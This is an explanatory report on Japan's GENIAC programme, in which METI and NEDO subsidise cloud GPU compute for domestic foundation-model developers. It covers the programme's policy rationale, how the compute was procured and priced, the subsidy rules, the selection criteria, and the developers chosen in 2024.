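# GENIAC: how Japan's economy ministry and NEDO designed public compute support for AI developers in 2024

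## Why METI and NEDO began to fund foundation models

A foundation model is a large AI model that developers train on a broad range of text, images or other data and then use to build many specific applications. ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022, runs on one. Training such a model takes a great deal of compute, or processing capacity, mainly from graphics processors (GPUs) that run in data centres for weeks or months.

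Japan's Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) makes the country's industrial policy. The New Energy and Industrial Technology Development Organization (NEDO) is a public agency that funds applied research on METI's behalf, in energy and many other fields. The two run GENIAC, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge, which helps developers in Japan train foundation models, chiefly by paying for compute. It also connects developers with one another, with organisations that hold useful data and with possible users.

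### From a Council paper to a call for applicants

The programme's reasoning goes back to the AI Strategy Council (AI戦略会議), a panel of eight outside experts that advises the Japanese government, chaired by University of Tokyo professor Yutaka Matsuo. Its members included the president of Sakura Internet, which sells the kind of computing capacity the Council would soon ask the state to support. On 26 May 2023 the Council published *AI に関する暫定的な論点整理*, a provisional summary of the issues that AI raised for Japan. Most of it concerns risks and everyday use, but METI built its case on the section of about a page and a half on Japan's ability to develop AI.

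The Council reasoned that AI moves fast and unpredictably, so a country that stays out of development loses access to the latest technical information and faces greater risk. It wanted Japan to have a basic research and development capacity as soon as possible, but doubted that the government's usual ways of promoting a technology would work. It thought the state should supply compute and data, leave model building to private organisations, and act quickly enough not to hold them back. Part of the urgency came from the Council's view that Japan, which had adopted the combustion engine and built a leading car industry, had decided too slowly and invested too little in the internet era.

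METI then set up a committee of experts to work out a support scheme. It reported in the notice *競争力ある生成AI基盤モデルの開発に係る事前調査について* that the committee had settled the outline, but did not name the members. On 8 September 2023 the AI Strategy Council (2023) heard a report on strengthening AI development, and two weeks later METI was ready to conduct a preliminary survey of the field.

METI ran a preliminary survey from 22 September to 11 October 2023, in which would-be developers filled in a trial application and e-mailed it to the ministry. Developers did not have to take part to be eligible for support, and doing so did not guarantee it. METI wanted the survey to help the real call run more smoothly, and warned that the answers might lead it to cap the size of awards. It had not yet chosen a compute supplier. It expected NEDO to open the call in late October and development to start around January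 2024.

NEDO opened the first call on 10 November 2023 and closed it on 11 December. METI did not use the name GENIAC in its announcement, *Call for Applicants Starts for Supporting the Development of Generative AI* (2023). The call was for the "development of competitive generative AI foundation models", one research theme in a larger programme on telecommunications. METI and NEDO introduced the name on 2 February 2024 in *GENIAC to be Launched as a Project for Enhancing Japan's Capability* (2024), and published the list of the first successful applicants the same day. In a later notice about its planned 2025 call, METI counted the November 2023 call as the first GENIAC call.

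### An AI theme in a telecommunications programme

The larger programme dates from April 2020 and concerns "post-5G" communication, meaning fifth-generation mobile networks with shorter delays and many more simultaneous connections, for use in factories and vehicles. By 2023 it had expanded from base stations and optical cables to advanced chip manufacturing and quantum computing. METI added foundation models in the 10 November 2023 version of its research plan, *ポスト５Ｇ情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業 研究開発計画* (2023).

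The stated link between generative AI and post-5G systems is that generative AI is a "killer application", a use that would make people want the network. METI expected self-driving vehicles, smart factories and logistics to use generative AI and so increase demand for computing. This is a weak argument about telecommunications. METI's goal for the new theme was a model with a clear advantage in international comparison, and neither that goal nor the conditions for applicants mention networks.

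The practical reasons for using an existing programme are clearer. NEDO already held a fund for it, and METI could add themes to the plan as technology and markets changed, as it had done many times since 2020. A new budget line would have been slower. METI did request one in *生成AIに係る情報処理基盤産業振興事業*, which sought 370 million yen to support foundation models from fiscal 2024, but that fiscal year began in April 2024, two months after the first cycle of development started.

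To fund foundation models through the old programme, METI made exceptions to its rules. Most of the programme's projects run for three to five years and face a formal review halfway, at which METI and NEDO can stop them. For foundation models, METI set a normal term of six months, dropped the midway review and waived the interim targets.

The programme set the division of labour. METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau writes the research plan, divides the budget, approves the choice of recipients and can give NEDO instructions. NEDO manages the fund, runs the calls for proposals and monitors each project. The developers do the work, and a separate support contractor organises their community and tests their models. According to METI's budget sheet, *ポスト５G情報通信システム基盤強化研究開発事業*, the state pays into NEDO's fund, and NEDO pays grants to companies, research institutes and universities. The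 sheet lists 677.3 billion yen from the fiscal 2023 supplementary budget for chips, networks and AI together. A foundation-model developer receives a grant towards its compute costs and pays for staff and data itself.

### The argument for building at home

METI gave its reasons in the survey notice and repeated them, often word for word, in the research plan. They form a short chain:

1. Generative AI will affect every industry.
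2. The ability to build foundation models decides how far Japan can use generative AI and how much it can innovate with it.
3. The field is so young that nobody can say in advance which models or teams to back.
4. The state should therefore collect ideas widely, choose among them and support the chosen ones briefly.

The figures behind the claim about every industry came from a study METI commissioned from Boston Consulting Group, *我が国における生成AI基盤モデル開発の加速化に向けた調査* (2024). In September 2023 the consultants surveyed 2,391 managers and people involved in decisions on new systems. They asked how much of each department's work generative AI could take over and whether the firm meant to adopt it. For each combination of industry and business function, they then multiplied the total labour cost by the share of work saved and the share of firms inclined to adopt. Labour costs totalled about 220 trillion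 yen, the average saving was 21% and the average inclination to adopt was 44%. The savings across all combinations added up to roughly 18 trillion yen.

The expected saving varied little between industries, which supports METI's argument. The inclination to adopt varied a lot, from 17% in nursing care to about 60% in car-making and pharmaceuticals. Both sets of figures rest on guesses that managers made within a year of ChatGPT's release. More importantly, they measure the value of using generative AI, which doesn't depend on where the model was developed. An insurer could save a fifth of its paperwork with either a Japanese or an American model.

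The argument then depends on the claim that Japan must be able to build foundation models itself. METI hedged this claim slightly in its English announcement of February 2024, writing that domestic capability "may determine the availability of this technology in Japan". The obvious objection is that Japanese firms could adapt a foreign model, or an open one whose trained weights anyone may download.

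Boston Consulting Group provided evidence for this objection. It classed Singapore and South Korea as countries that let others build models and promote their use at home, although its page on South Korea also describes a government-backed effort to foster foundation models there. Among the Japanese models it listed was one that the start-up ELYZA had built on Llama 2, an open model from the American company Meta. ELYZA made a model that worked in Japanese by training Llama 2 on a further 18 billion tokens (pieces of words), less than one per cent of the 2 trillion that Meta had used for the original. The self-driving company Turing had also started from Llama 2. Other developers, including the laboratory of Matsuo, the Council's chair, had trained their own models.

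Whether adaptation is enough depends partly on how the market develops, and the consultants described two possible futures. In the first, model size remains decisive, regulators agree on worldwide standards and customers pick the best performer, so a few global models dominate. In the second, regulators require models and data to stay in their own region, specialised models add most of the value and customers use several models at once. Japanese models have an obvious place only in the second. The consultants did not predict which would happen, and thought both kinds of model might coexist.

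METI's reply to the objection focused more on skills and risk than on owning a model. When the first call opened, METI wrote that being able to develop foundation models lets companies manage the risks of generative AI while they innovate, and that Japan needed to train highly skilled software developers. Its budget request argued more strongly that spreading the technology with due regard to its risks requires understanding how foundation models are built, and that Japan would gain this understanding by building some. The AI Strategy Council had made the same point in May, and had also warned that Japan's digital trade deficit, which it put at about 4 trillion yen, could grow and that foreign suppliers could cut Japan off.

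These replies are not equally strong. The fear of a cut-off applies fully to a model that a company reaches over the internet, but much less to an open model already running on a Japanese server, where Japan can lose at most the next version. The trade deficit argument is weakened by the scheme's first call, which bought its compute from Google Cloud. The skills argument is the strongest, because adapting somebody else's model teaches only part of the work. A team that starts from an existing model never has to choose the data for training one from scratch, or find out why a very large training run fails.

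METI was willing to support both building new models and tuning existing ones. The survey notice and the research plan both listed seven kinds of eligible work. Four were new models: language models, models for images and other non-language data, models that combine the two, and models for a specialised field. The other three involved tuning an existing model with general data such as Japanese text, with data from one field, or with dialogues for a particular task. Large language models were to be the main focus, but a firm that planned to adapt a foreign model could apply. METI also defined "domestic" loosely. Applicants had to put their main development base in Japan and commit to long-term development there, but the Japanese subsidiary of a foreign company could qualify.

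Later projects had difficulties both with adapting foreign models and with training large ones. At a progress meeting in January 2025, several teams from the second cycle were building on foreign models (GENIAC, 2025). ABEJA had saved a great deal of work by starting from Qwen2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Its tests were going well, but the model occasionally answered in Chinese, even after further training on Japanese and English. ABEJA suspected that the cause was either a technique it had applied to the base model or traces of Chinese in the synthetic data that Qwen's developers had used. Stockmark was preparing to train a model with 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). METI had said it wanted Japan to know how to do this sort of work, but too little was known about getting good results at that size, so Stockmark first ran a trial with a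 15-billion-parameter model.

Supporters of domestic capability have had different aims. Takuya Watanabe, METI's director for AI industry strategy, told the same meeting that GENIAC existed to ensure a "sustainable development capacity" in Japan. According to MLex's *Japan not seeking domestic AI replacement of US foundation models*, Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawmaker who shaped the ruling party's AI policy, said Japan was not trying to compete head-on with American models. Japan's Digital Agency, by contrast, considers it essential that the government's own AI service use models developed in Japan and suited to Japanese vocabulary and cultural values. The OECD, in its directory of AI policies, describes GENIAC as a way to reduce dependence on foreign AI infrastructure, which is closer to the Council's fear of a cut-off than to METI's case in 2023.

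The Institute of Geoeconomics, a Tokyo think tank, was more sceptical. In *The Geoeconomics of Generative AI Development Race*, published in October 2025, it urged Japan to choose the path of a "middle power" and recognise the limits of pursuing leadership. Makoto Shiono, who heads the institute's group on emerging technology, wrote in the foreword to the Japanese edition, *生成AIの開発競争をめぐる地経学* (2025), that AI becomes national power only when combined with money, people, compute and institutions. A compute subsidy directly supplies one of these. But the institute also held that foundation models carry the values of the text they are trained on, so a country that exports its models exports its ideas. This gives even a country that will not lead a reason to have some models of its own.

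### Backing many teams, briefly

METI also had to decide how to spend the money. It wrote that generative AI was at an early stage and that it could not specify in advance which models to develop or who should develop them. The Council had said in May that nobody knew whether one large system would dominate or whether fields such as medicine and law would each have their own.

This kind of ignorance is a fair reason to spread the money and keep each commitment short, since a wrong choice then wastes little money. But short commitments fit less well with the argument that the funding would build skills. A developer can train a model in six months, but that is hardly enough time to train a generation of engineers. METI was also asking developers for a long-term commitment while offering them only half a year of support. The ministry seems to have recognized the problem, because in its fiscal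 2024 budget request it planned three years of support, with the field narrowing in stages until only globally competitive developers remained. It later issued further GENIAC calls.

In the autumn of 2023 METI held that nobody could yet name the right developers, and it asked anyone with a base in Japan to send in a plan. By July 2026 the government was willing to choose a single group. Asia Times reported that month that it would fund Noetra, a new consortium of SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda, to build a national foundation model with a public research institute. Noetra's president, Hironobu Tanba, also a senior executive at SoftBank, argued that sovereign AI matters more once AI plays a core role in business.

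## The compute shortage and the purchase of cloud capacity

Japan already had a public computer for AI when METI designed GENIAC. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST), a public research body under METI, opened the AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure (ABCI) in August 2018 for use by its own researchers and by companies and universities. It was the largest machine of its kind in the country. In slides from September 2024, METI listed ABCI's speed as 0.8 EFLOPS (one EFLOPS is a billion billion arithmetic operations a second) and said it had about 3,000 users. METI believed that the developers of the world's leading foundation models had used at least ten times as much capacity.

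This comparison oversimplifies the shortage. The 3,000 users were individuals in 556 groups, working on everything from drug discovery to image recognition, so they were not all trying to develop foundation models. METI also compared speeds, but a training run requires a total number of operations, and a machine a tenth as fast can finish the same run in ten times as long. Such a delay was still a problem because the field changes every few months and ABCI had to serve all its other users.

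### Price, scarcity and connection

A developer could be short of compute because GPUs cost too much, suppliers had none to spare, or the developer could not get enough of them connected.

The price was too high for most start-ups. For the first call, METI set a provisional price of 14 million yen a month per node, a server with eight Nvidia H100 GPUs, in *計算リソースについて*, its paper on computing resources. At that price, fifty nodes for six months came to 4.2 billion yen.

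Developers with money could not be sure of getting compute. METI's September 2024 slides describe a market in which only the few players able to secure enough compute could build competitive AI. A start-up that wants several hundred GPUs for half a year may well be less attractive to a cloud provider than a large company that signs for several years. Solving this problem requires a buyer with some bargaining power, which a subsidy alone does not provide.

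The links between GPUs matter because a large model does not fit on one GPU. A model with 100 billion parameters takes up about 200 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, and training needs several times more memory than storing the model. Developers therefore split the work over many GPUs, which have to exchange results constantly. If the links are slow, the GPUs sit idle until data arrives. Four hundred GPUs in one well-connected cluster are therefore far more useful for training a large model than the same number scattered over several data centres.

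Such clusters were hard to get in Japan. AIST ran a competition that offered one research group the chance to occupy the maximum number of ABCI's nodes, according to its *Application Procedure for ABCI Grand Challenge 2023*. Matsuoka, a researcher who later joined GENIAC, told METI in an interview that his group had sometimes bought its own GPUs but had found it hard to scale up that way.

Developers need to know how to run a cluster as well as have access to one. Amazon Web Services (AWS), which supplied GENIAC's second development cycle, gave developers standard cluster designs, training sessions and special support teams, according to AWS News' *Beyond accelerators* (2025). AWS has an interest in presenting its help as useful, but few Japanese teams had probably had much practice using hundreds of GPUs at once.

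### How the purchase worked

METI chose Google Cloud sometime between its preliminary survey and the opening of the first call. In the call documents, it gave no reasons for choosing Google, or for choosing Microsoft and then Amazon in 2024, and it mentioned no tender or selection criteria. It reserved the right to send developers to a different provider.

The arrangement had some diplomatic value. CPOstrategy's *Japan's AI aspirations depend on GPU procurement capabilities* (2024) quotes a White House statement welcoming the computing resources that Google and Microsoft were contributing to Japanese model developers. The statement was made around the time of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida's state visit that year. The US government was evidently pleased with the choice of suppliers, but that doesn't explain how METI chose them.

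The state first reserved computing capacity in bulk, and the developers then became the customers. METI assigned procurement to NEDO in its English announcement, but in a July 2024 paper it said that it had secured the GPUs from the provider itself.

METI then divided the capacity into three slots. Slot A was 50 nodes for the full six months. Slot B was 32 nodes and Slot C was 31, both for the last two months. An applicant chose one slot and estimated its costs at the provisional price, which included a 10% margin for storage, other computing costs and exchange rate changes. An applicant with more ambitious goals could ask for up to 100 nodes, but could not change the dates.

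The programme was small by METI's own yardstick. At the provisional price, 100 nodes for six months cost 8.4 billion yen, the entire budget in METI's research plan. A single successful applicant with the largest request and a full subsidy would have used up the money. An H100 performs roughly a thousandth of an EFLOPS at the precision common in AI training, so those 100 nodes had a combined speed of about 0.8 EFLOPS, the same as ABCI's. GENIAC could therefore rent roughly a second ABCI for half a year and share it among a handful of teams instead of 3,000 people. This was a great improvement for each team, but each still had far less than ten times ABCI's capacity.

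After selection, the developer signed a contract with the cloud company. In the additional call, NEDO accepted only applicants that could sign within about a month of being told of their selection. Developers also had to follow instructions from METI and the support contractor on which provider to use, for how many hours and at what volume. NEDO then subsidised the bill.

METI normally capped the eligible cost at the market price of a node plus 10%, multiplied by the nodes and months awarded. It had a separate rule for developers that bought extra capacity with their own money:

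Y = X × (m × t) / (M × T)

Here X is the price of the whole contract, M and T are the nodes and months in it, and m and t are the nodes and months that NEDO had agreed to support. If Y was lower than the normal cap, Y became the cap. Suppose a developer with slot A signed for 80 nodes over six months at a discounted 6 billion yen. NEDO would support 300 of the 480 node-months, so the cap would be 3.75 billion yen instead of the usual 4.2 billion. The rule prevented a developer from buying in volume, charging the supported part at full price and keeping the discount.

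### Who paid for idle GPUs

In GENIAC's additional call, METI warned applicants that they would owe the price of their nodes for the whole period, used or not, whereas cloud customers can often pay only for what they use. Developers also had to keep the number of nodes constant, so they could not take 30 nodes in the first month and 40 afterwards, or stop after a month.

The rule suited a provider that had set capacity aside, but it suited model development badly because teams prepare data, run small trials and fix faults before they need the full cluster. Matsuoka thought the ideal was to use the latest GPUs and increase their number as needed at each phase, which the rule forbade. METI tried to limit the waste by telling applicants not to request too many nodes and having reviewers check that they would use the nodes efficiently.

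The developer and NEDO split the cost of an idle GPU in the same proportions as the rest of the bill. In the additional call, a start-up paid a third of that cost and a large company paid half. Under the first call's terms, a start-up paid nothing for an idle GPU within its award, so it had little financial reason to ask for fewer. METI did not state in either paper who would have paid for reserved nodes that no developer took.

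### The two calls compared

The additional call was much smaller and asked more of start-ups.

| | First call | Additional call |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 10 November to 11 December 2023 | 16 February to 18 March 2024 |
| Budget | 8.45 billion yen | 1 billion yen |
| Provider | Google Cloud | Microsoft Azure |
| Development time | Six months | About three months |
| Nodes per developer | 50, 32 or 31, with up to 100 on request | Up to 60 |
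| Subsidy for smaller firms and academic bodies | Whole eligible cost | Two thirds |
| Subsidy for large firms | Half | Half |

The budget figure for the first call comes from METI's September 2024 slides. It is slightly higher than the 8.4 billion yen in the research plan, which METI had warned might rise. For the additional call, METI gave applicants the price of an Azure node only on request. If that price was close to Google's, one start-up using 60 nodes for three months would have needed a subsidy of about 1.7 billion yen, well over that call's entire budget. The node limit was therefore a poor guide to how much a developer could expect to win.

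Developers also had less computing time than the schedule suggested, because METI expected the contract and setup to take about a week, leaving two months and three weeks. Developers from the additional call started on 24 May and had to finish on 15 August, the same day as those from the first call.

On a compute bill of 300 million yen, for example, a start-up paid nothing under the first call, because the fixed-amount subsidy covered the whole eligible cost up to the award. Under the additional call, it paid 100 million yen. A large firm paid 150 million yen under both calls.

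METI did not explain why it cut the rate for start-ups. The post-5G programme normally requires companies to bear part of the cost of subsidised projects, and the first call had been an exception. Paying part of the cost also gives developers a reason to request only what they need. But 100 million yen is a large sum for a young company, and the programme existed partly because such companies could not afford GPUs. NEDO still allowed full funding of compute for an academic partner in a company's project.

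NEDO could ask a developer to repay part of the subsidy from later profits, and METI's research plan contains a formula for the post-5G programme as a whole. The formula subtracts the project's eligible cost from the developer's accumulated profit from the product, multiplies the result by the subsidy's share of total spending on the project, and deducts any earlier repayments. A start-up whose model never made money would owe nothing. If the start-up whose bill of 300 million yen NEDO paid in full spent another 300 million of its own on the project and later made a profit of 500 million, subtracting the eligible cost would leave 200 million. The subsidy covered half of the total spending, so the start-up would owe half of that, or 100 million yen.

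### Paying American cloud companies

GENIAC was meant to build national capability, but the compute subsidies in its first cycle paid for Google and Microsoft services. METI itself saw reliance on foreign computing services as a problem. In its September 2024 slides, it put Japan's 2023 digital trade deficit at 5.4 trillion yen, blamed part of the deficit on this growing reliance, and argued for building large-scale compute in Japan for reasons of economic security, trade and quality of service.

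The best defence of METI's decision to buy cloud capacity is that it let developers start sooner. They began work in February 2024, when most of the new domestic capacity did not exist. In December 2023, METI was still surveying companies that might build computing facilities with support under Japan's economic security law. It expected to take applications in February and March, and in April it announced support for five companies, which then had to buy and install their machines. If METI had waited for them, GENIAC's first cycle would probably have started after the date it actually ended.

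The defence is incomplete because METI had already supported five domestic computing projects from the fiscal 2022 supplementary budget and did not say whether it had considered any of them as suppliers for the first call. They may have been too small or too late, but METI published no comparison.

Most of the public money for compute went to facilities in Japan. The fiscal 2023 supplementary budget set aside 116.6 billion yen for private operators and 40 billion for ABCI, compared with 29 billion for speeding up AI development through the post-5G fund. By September 2024 METI had approved six private projects with a combined maximum subsidy of about 114.6 billion yen. The largest maximums were 50.1 billion for Sakura Internet, whose president sat on the AI Strategy Council, 42.1 billion for SoftBank, and 10.2 billion for the telecommunications company KDDI. METI expected these projects and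 ABCI's expansion to help Japan meet a target of 60 EFLOPS of domestic compute by the end of fiscal 2027.

The 40 billion yen was meant to raise ABCI from 0.8 to 4.25 EFLOPS, or as much as 8.5 in the calculations that generative AI uses. insideHPC's *HPE-Nvidia 6 AI Exaflops Supercomputer to Be Installed at AIST Research Organization* (2024) gives a third figure for the upgrade, so EFLOPS comparisons need some caution. The new machine, ABCI 3.0, became available to companies and universities for foundation models in January 2025, according to Asia Times, five months after the first cycle ended.

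These subsidies addressed only part of the objection. The American companies HPE and Nvidia supplied the new ABCI, and Sakura Internet also relied on Nvidia's GPUs. Japan gained data centres, operating skill and machines that no foreign cloud company could switch off, but the most expensive components were still American. The same complaint came up in 2026, when the consortium Noetra launched a computing platform with Nvidia to build a national model under METI's trillion-yen FRONTia project. IDC's *Japan's National AI Infrastructure* (2026) calls the result "a sovereignty built on dependence".

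American companies supplied the computing capacity for GENIAC's first cycle, although the OECD describes the programme as a way to reduce dependence on foreign AI infrastructure. METI and NEDO did not state in the call papers where the machines were located. Their location in the second cycle is also unclear. AWS set up its machines for GENIAC "across multiple regions", but it has one region in Tokyo and another in Osaka, so the machines could all have been in Japan, though developers using them would still have depended on a foreign operator.

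### From bulk purchase to private deals

METI began to withdraw from buying compute about a month before the first cycle ended. In the call that opened on 16 July 2024, it required every applicant to propose its own deal with a compute provider. It still offered an optional bulk purchase, now from AWS. A developer that chose this option could have up to 100 nodes, again in a constant number and at full price whether or not it used them. A developer that made its own deal could decide how many GPUs it wanted and for how long within the six-month project.

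AWS remained an important supplier. METI (2024) reported from the opening event that NEDO had selected 20 developers for compute support in that cycle. AWS served 12 organisations, according to its own account in HKU SPACE's *Beyond accelerators*. It started 127 H100 servers, with more than 1,000 GPUs in total, in a single day. It also supplied 24 servers that used Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, which METI had not listed in its bulk offer.

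Under the new terms, developers could choose a Japanese cloud company, which greatly weakened the objection to American suppliers. But they had to negotiate on their own, and reviewers judged them partly on how firm their plans for obtaining compute were. A small team without contacts in the cloud business was probably better off under the old system. Developers also took on the exchange-rate risk. In the first call, METI had built an allowance for it into the price of a node, but applicants now had to make their own forecast and include it in their budget.

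Developers could not buy compute from public research institutes or national universities. This rule appears to have excluded the ABCI supercomputer, which METI was paying 40 billion yen to expand, because AIST, a national research institute, runs it.

METI kept the subsidy rates of the additional call but changed what the money could buy. Developers could now claim for data preparation if they hired another company to do it. They could also use subsidised compute to build tools around a model and to let outside users try it for free. METI tightened its rules on adapting foreign models. In 2023 it had accepted any kind of tuning. From July 2024 developers could still do further large-scale training on a foreign model, but lighter fine-tuning counted as foundation-model development only if the original model was Japanese.

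The call that NEDO opened on 14 March 2025 no longer included the bulk option. METI told all applicants to secure their own compute for six months from August. They could sign for a longer period, but NEDO would not pay for time outside the project or for any contract signed before it had formally approved the grant. METI favoured applicants that planned to let outside users try their models, and judged the others more on novelty and technical performance.

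NEDO took applications for the next call from 27 January to 19 March 2026. METI kept nearly the same terms, with six months of support from late July, but its paper on computing resources no longer listed outsourced data preparation as an eligible cost. METI announced the 16 successful projects in June in *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026). By then the state's role in obtaining GPUs for GENIAC was to check each applicant's plan and pay a share of the cost.

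## How applicants were screened and who was chosen

GENIAC had enough GPUs for only a handful of teams in its first cycle, so METI and NEDO had to choose between applicants. When the first call opened, METI announced that experts would examine the proposals and that support would go to models with good prospects for competitiveness and wider effects, but it listed no criteria. When METI launched GENIAC on the day of the first awards, it did not say how many had applied, so the success rate is unknown.

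METI and NEDO set out the entry conditions, review stages and criteria for the additional call of February 2024. The rules for the first call are much less clear, but reviewers probably followed similar ones, because METI's draft criteria of September 2023 and the final criteria of February 2024 agree on most points.

### Entry conditions

Companies, universities and other research bodies in Japan could apply, alone or together. Applicants needed a long-term commitment to Japan, such as a main development base there, but METI and NEDO did not say how many years counted as long term.

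Eligibility depended more on where the work took place than on who owned the company, so Japanese subsidiaries of foreign firms could apply. An applicant could bring in a foreign company or university for its special skills or facilities, or to help win an international standard, but the foreign partner could not receive the subsidy. This makes sense if the aim is to build skills in Japan, since engineers learn much the same things whoever owns their employer. It does less to guard against the foreign cut-off that the AI Strategy Council feared.

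Applicants had to show that they could pay their share of the cost and explain, with figures, how the project would help the Japanese economy, for instance through jobs, exports or licence income. In the additional call, they also had to be ready to sign with the cloud provider within about a month of selection.

By January 2026, METI and NEDO had dropped the long-term commitment from the entry conditions and asked only for a research base in Japan. They were now more worried about technology leaks, so they required developers to limit the number of staff with access to core technology, use pay or promotion to keep those staff from leaving, and get a confidentiality promise from any who left.

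### Three stages of review

METI's Commerce and Information Policy Bureau screened the proposals first. NEDO then screened them again, and its contract and subsidy committee made the final choice. However, under METI's policy for fiscal 2024, NEDO had to report its screening results to METI and get the ministry's approval before choosing the recipients.

Outside experts from universities, research institutes and companies sat on the selection committee. This created a risk of conflicts of interest, because someone qualified to judge a plan for a very large model may well work for a competitor. NEDO and METI tried to choose experts without such conflicts. They then showed each expert the proposal's title, the names of the organisations and lead researchers, and a technical summary of up to 300 characters, and asked whether the expert had a conflict. Applicants could also name people they considered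 conflicted.

The field was small. Matsuo's laboratory at the University of Tokyo won an award in the first call. The AI Strategy Council had no part in the review as METI and NEDO described it, but Matsuo, as its chair, had helped argue for the funding.

The experts had a duty of confidentiality, but applicants could still withhold part of a proposal from them, at the risk of a lower score because the experts had less information. The committees met in private, and NEDO answered no questions about their discussions. In 2024, unsuccessful applicants could expect to hear only that they had failed. In the 2026 call, NEDO committed to giving unsuccessful applicants reasons and to publishing the reviewers' names with the results.

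The support contractor also helped with the committees. NEDO wanted it to organise the meetings, prepare documents and handle the paperwork for both the selection and the final evaluation.

NEDO aimed to decide within 55 days of the deadline, and it published the first winners 53 days after the first call closed. For the additional call, it planned to notify applicants in late April 2024, about six weeks after the deadline, and Fujitsu announced its selection on 17 May. The process was quick for a public grant with three review stages, and it had to be, because every week of review delayed the start of development.

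### The nine criteria

METI and NEDO published nine criteria in February 2024, in three groups.

| Group | Criterion | What reviewers looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | Fit with the programme (compulsory) | Matches the programme's aims and respects rights in data and existing models |
| | Novelty | A possible breakthrough or new value; fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics |
| | Target performance | Ambitious and justified numerical targets, given the number of nodes requested |
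| | Feasibility | A workable plan and an efficient estimate of compute |
| Applicant's ability | Track record | Experience with foundation models and large numbers of GPUs; users' views of earlier models |
| | Team | Enough people for the work; a contribution to Japan's pool of AI developers |
| Commercial use | Openness and benefit to society | Publication of methods, models, code and data |
| | Market size | A large enough market and a sound estimate of it |
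| | Business plan | Concrete plans, including for sales abroad |

The economy ministry and NEDO said that performance and openness would count most, but that openness would not be a condition of support. They did not publish the points or percentages for each criterion. Reviewers would judge developers without a track record mainly on novelty, and developers of models for a particular field mainly on market size and the business plan. Companies could earn extra points for pledging to raise wages or for holding government certificates for supporting women, parents or young workers.

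METI had published a draft of these criteria with its preliminary survey in September 2023. The draft had ten items because it listed the sensible use of compute separately. In the final version, METI and NEDO moved this item into feasibility and paid more attention to GPUs in other criteria. Reviewers now had to weigh performance targets against the number of nodes requested and consider whether the team had used many GPUs before.

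Two other additions are more informative about policy. Under the draft, reviewers would have judged the team only on whether it could do the work. By February 2024 they also had to consider whether the project would strengthen Japan's supply of AI developers, which was METI's best argument for the scheme. The special treatment for makers of specialised models was also new. In September METI had expected to support mainly general language models, because they have many uses and developers can take what they learn to other models.

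Safety played a minor part in the screening. Reviewers considered fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics as part of novelty, and METI's examples were an open development process and measures against toxic output or hallucination (plausible but false statements). This grouping is odd because a developer that carefully applies well-known safety methods is not doing anything novel. These factors therefore probably counted most for newcomers, whom reviewers judged mainly on novelty.

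The screening included no separate test for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone carry out a cyberattack or make a weapon. NEDO reminded applicants about export controls, but those concern the transfer of technology abroad. The omission probably mattered little in 2024, when each team had far less compute than the leading foreign developers. Still, METI and NEDO did not strengthen this part of the criteria as models improved. By the March 2025 call they had removed the line on fairness and transparency, and they did not restore it in 2026.

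### How the rules treated three kinds of applicant

A start-up that had never trained a foundation model could apply, and in the two screenings a new idea could make up for its lack of a record. NEDO's contract and subsidy committee then applied its own general standards, which included a record of business in a related field and a sound financial base. METI and NEDO made no exception to these standards for newcomers. NEDO also asked companies for three years of accounts, but it must have been flexible about this, since one of the winners, Kotoba Technologies, was founded only in 2023.

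None of the ten developers chosen in the first cycle seems to have been a complete beginner. Kotoba's founders had done generative AI research at American universities, and the company was already developing language models on Fugaku, a Japanese supercomputer. Stockmark had released a model with 13 billion parameters in October 2023. The rule for newcomers may have helped young companies whose people were already experienced.

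A strong company that wanted to keep its model closed could also apply, but it would do badly on openness, one of the two criteria that counted most. Exactly how much each criterion counted was not published, so the company could not know whether excellent performance would make up for that. It could still get some credit for openness by publishing details of how it built the model.

Most of the ten developers promised to release something. The National Institute of Informatics, the University of Tokyo, Preferred Elements, Kotoba and Fujitsu all planned to publish models, and Stockmark told the other developers in May 2024 that the model it was developing was already public. No such promise from ABEJA, Sakana AI or ELYZA appears in METI's accounts of the opening meetings, although these companies may have made one in their proposals. Promising to release work seems to have helped applicants,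 but it does not seem to have been required.

The third case is a company with a model for one industry. Focusing on one industry suited a small developer with good data and customers in its field, because it did not have to compete mainly on general performance. The company had to show that its market was big enough and within its reach. This is hard for a model that would be useful to the public but earn little, such as one for a rare disease. If the company was also new to foundation models, two rules applied at once, and METI and NEDO did not say whether novelty or the business plan would take priority.

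### The ten developers of the first cycle

On 2 February 2024 NEDO named seven developers from the first call. They were five start-ups and two research institutions (MLex, *Japanese AI startups chosen by METI to develop domestic generative AI*, 2024). In May NEDO added three companies from the additional call. The table combines NEDO's official project titles with what the developers told METI.

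| Developer | Call | Project |
|---|---|---|
| ABEJA | First | A general language model as a base for specialised ones |
| Sakana AI | First | A small, efficient model for agents that act on their own |
| National Institute of Informatics | First | An open model with 175 billion parameters and strong Japanese |
| Stockmark | First | A business model with far fewer hallucinations |
| Turing | First | A model combining images and language for self-driving cars |
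| University of Tokyo | First | Open models with a range of Japanese language skills |
| Preferred Elements | First | A 100-billion-parameter model for text, images and sound, and trials towards one trillion |
| ELYZA | Additional | A large Japanese model made by combining models |
| Kotoba Technologies | Additional | A model that takes in and produces speech directly |
| Fujitsu | Additional | Language models for logical reasoning |

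Stockmark's proposal is an example of what an "ambitious numerical target" could mean. The company aimed to train a model with 100 billion parameters from scratch and to suppress at least 90% of hallucinations (Stockmark, 2024). It planned to use business data that it had collected over seven years and feedback from 300 large companies. It argued that office staff spend 65% of their working time gathering information and preparing documents from text, and that existing models were too unreliable to help them much.

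The National Institute of Informatics had a stronger case on openness. METI (2024) reported that its director, Sadao Kurohashi, told the opening event that the institute would publish its models, source code, know-how and failures. When GPUs are scarce, publishing failures can save another team from wasting a month of compute on the same mistake. The University of Tokyo centred its bid on training people and planned to recruit team members from those who had completed its course.

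The three later projects had only about three months and were somewhat narrower. ELYZA planned to use a "mixture of experts", a design that uses only part of the model for each piece of text and so reduces the computation needed to run it. Kotoba proposed models of up to 7 billion parameters for Japanese and English speech. Most speech systems turn sound into text, process the text and turn it back into sound. Kotoba wanted to use one model for the whole process, and said few developers anywhere were attempting this, according to METI's *Kick Off Meeting for Selected Projects from February 2024 Call* (2024).

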